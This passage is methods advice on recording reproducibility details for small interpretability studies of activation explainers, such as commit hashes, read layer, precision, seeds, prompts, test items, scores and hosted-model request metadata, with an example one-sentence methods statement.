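If there isn't time to record every field, the most urgent ones are those that nobody can recover later. Anyone can compute the digests of a public commit next year, but a returned model name or an answer is lost if it isn't saved. For his main set of requests, Schwarz kept the generator's temperature, seeds, software version and file digests. His records for older sets are less complete, and he couldn't fill all the gaps afterwards.

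A small study of an explainer should keep at least:

- the repositories and commit hashes of the target model and every part of the explainer;
- the read layer with its counting convention, and an unchanged copy of nla_meta.yaml or the equivalent settings;
- the precision of each model, the type of GPU and an exported list of installed software versions;
- the prompts, sampling settings, seeds and number of samples;
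- the test items, the scoring code and the name of any judge model;
- every output with its score.

For a hosted model, the user records the host's address, the model names requested and returned, and the time of each request instead of commit hashes and hardware. Saving the complete response captures several of these details, but the user needs to remove any access keys before sharing it. Keeping the test items also allows a later anchor run while the endpoint still exists.

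A script can write most of this to a text file beside the results at the start of each run. The paper may need only one sentence, such as "We read the output of block 41 of google/gemma-3-27b-it with kitft's L41 verbalizer in bfloat16, sampling eight explanations per activation", and a link to the file with the hashes.
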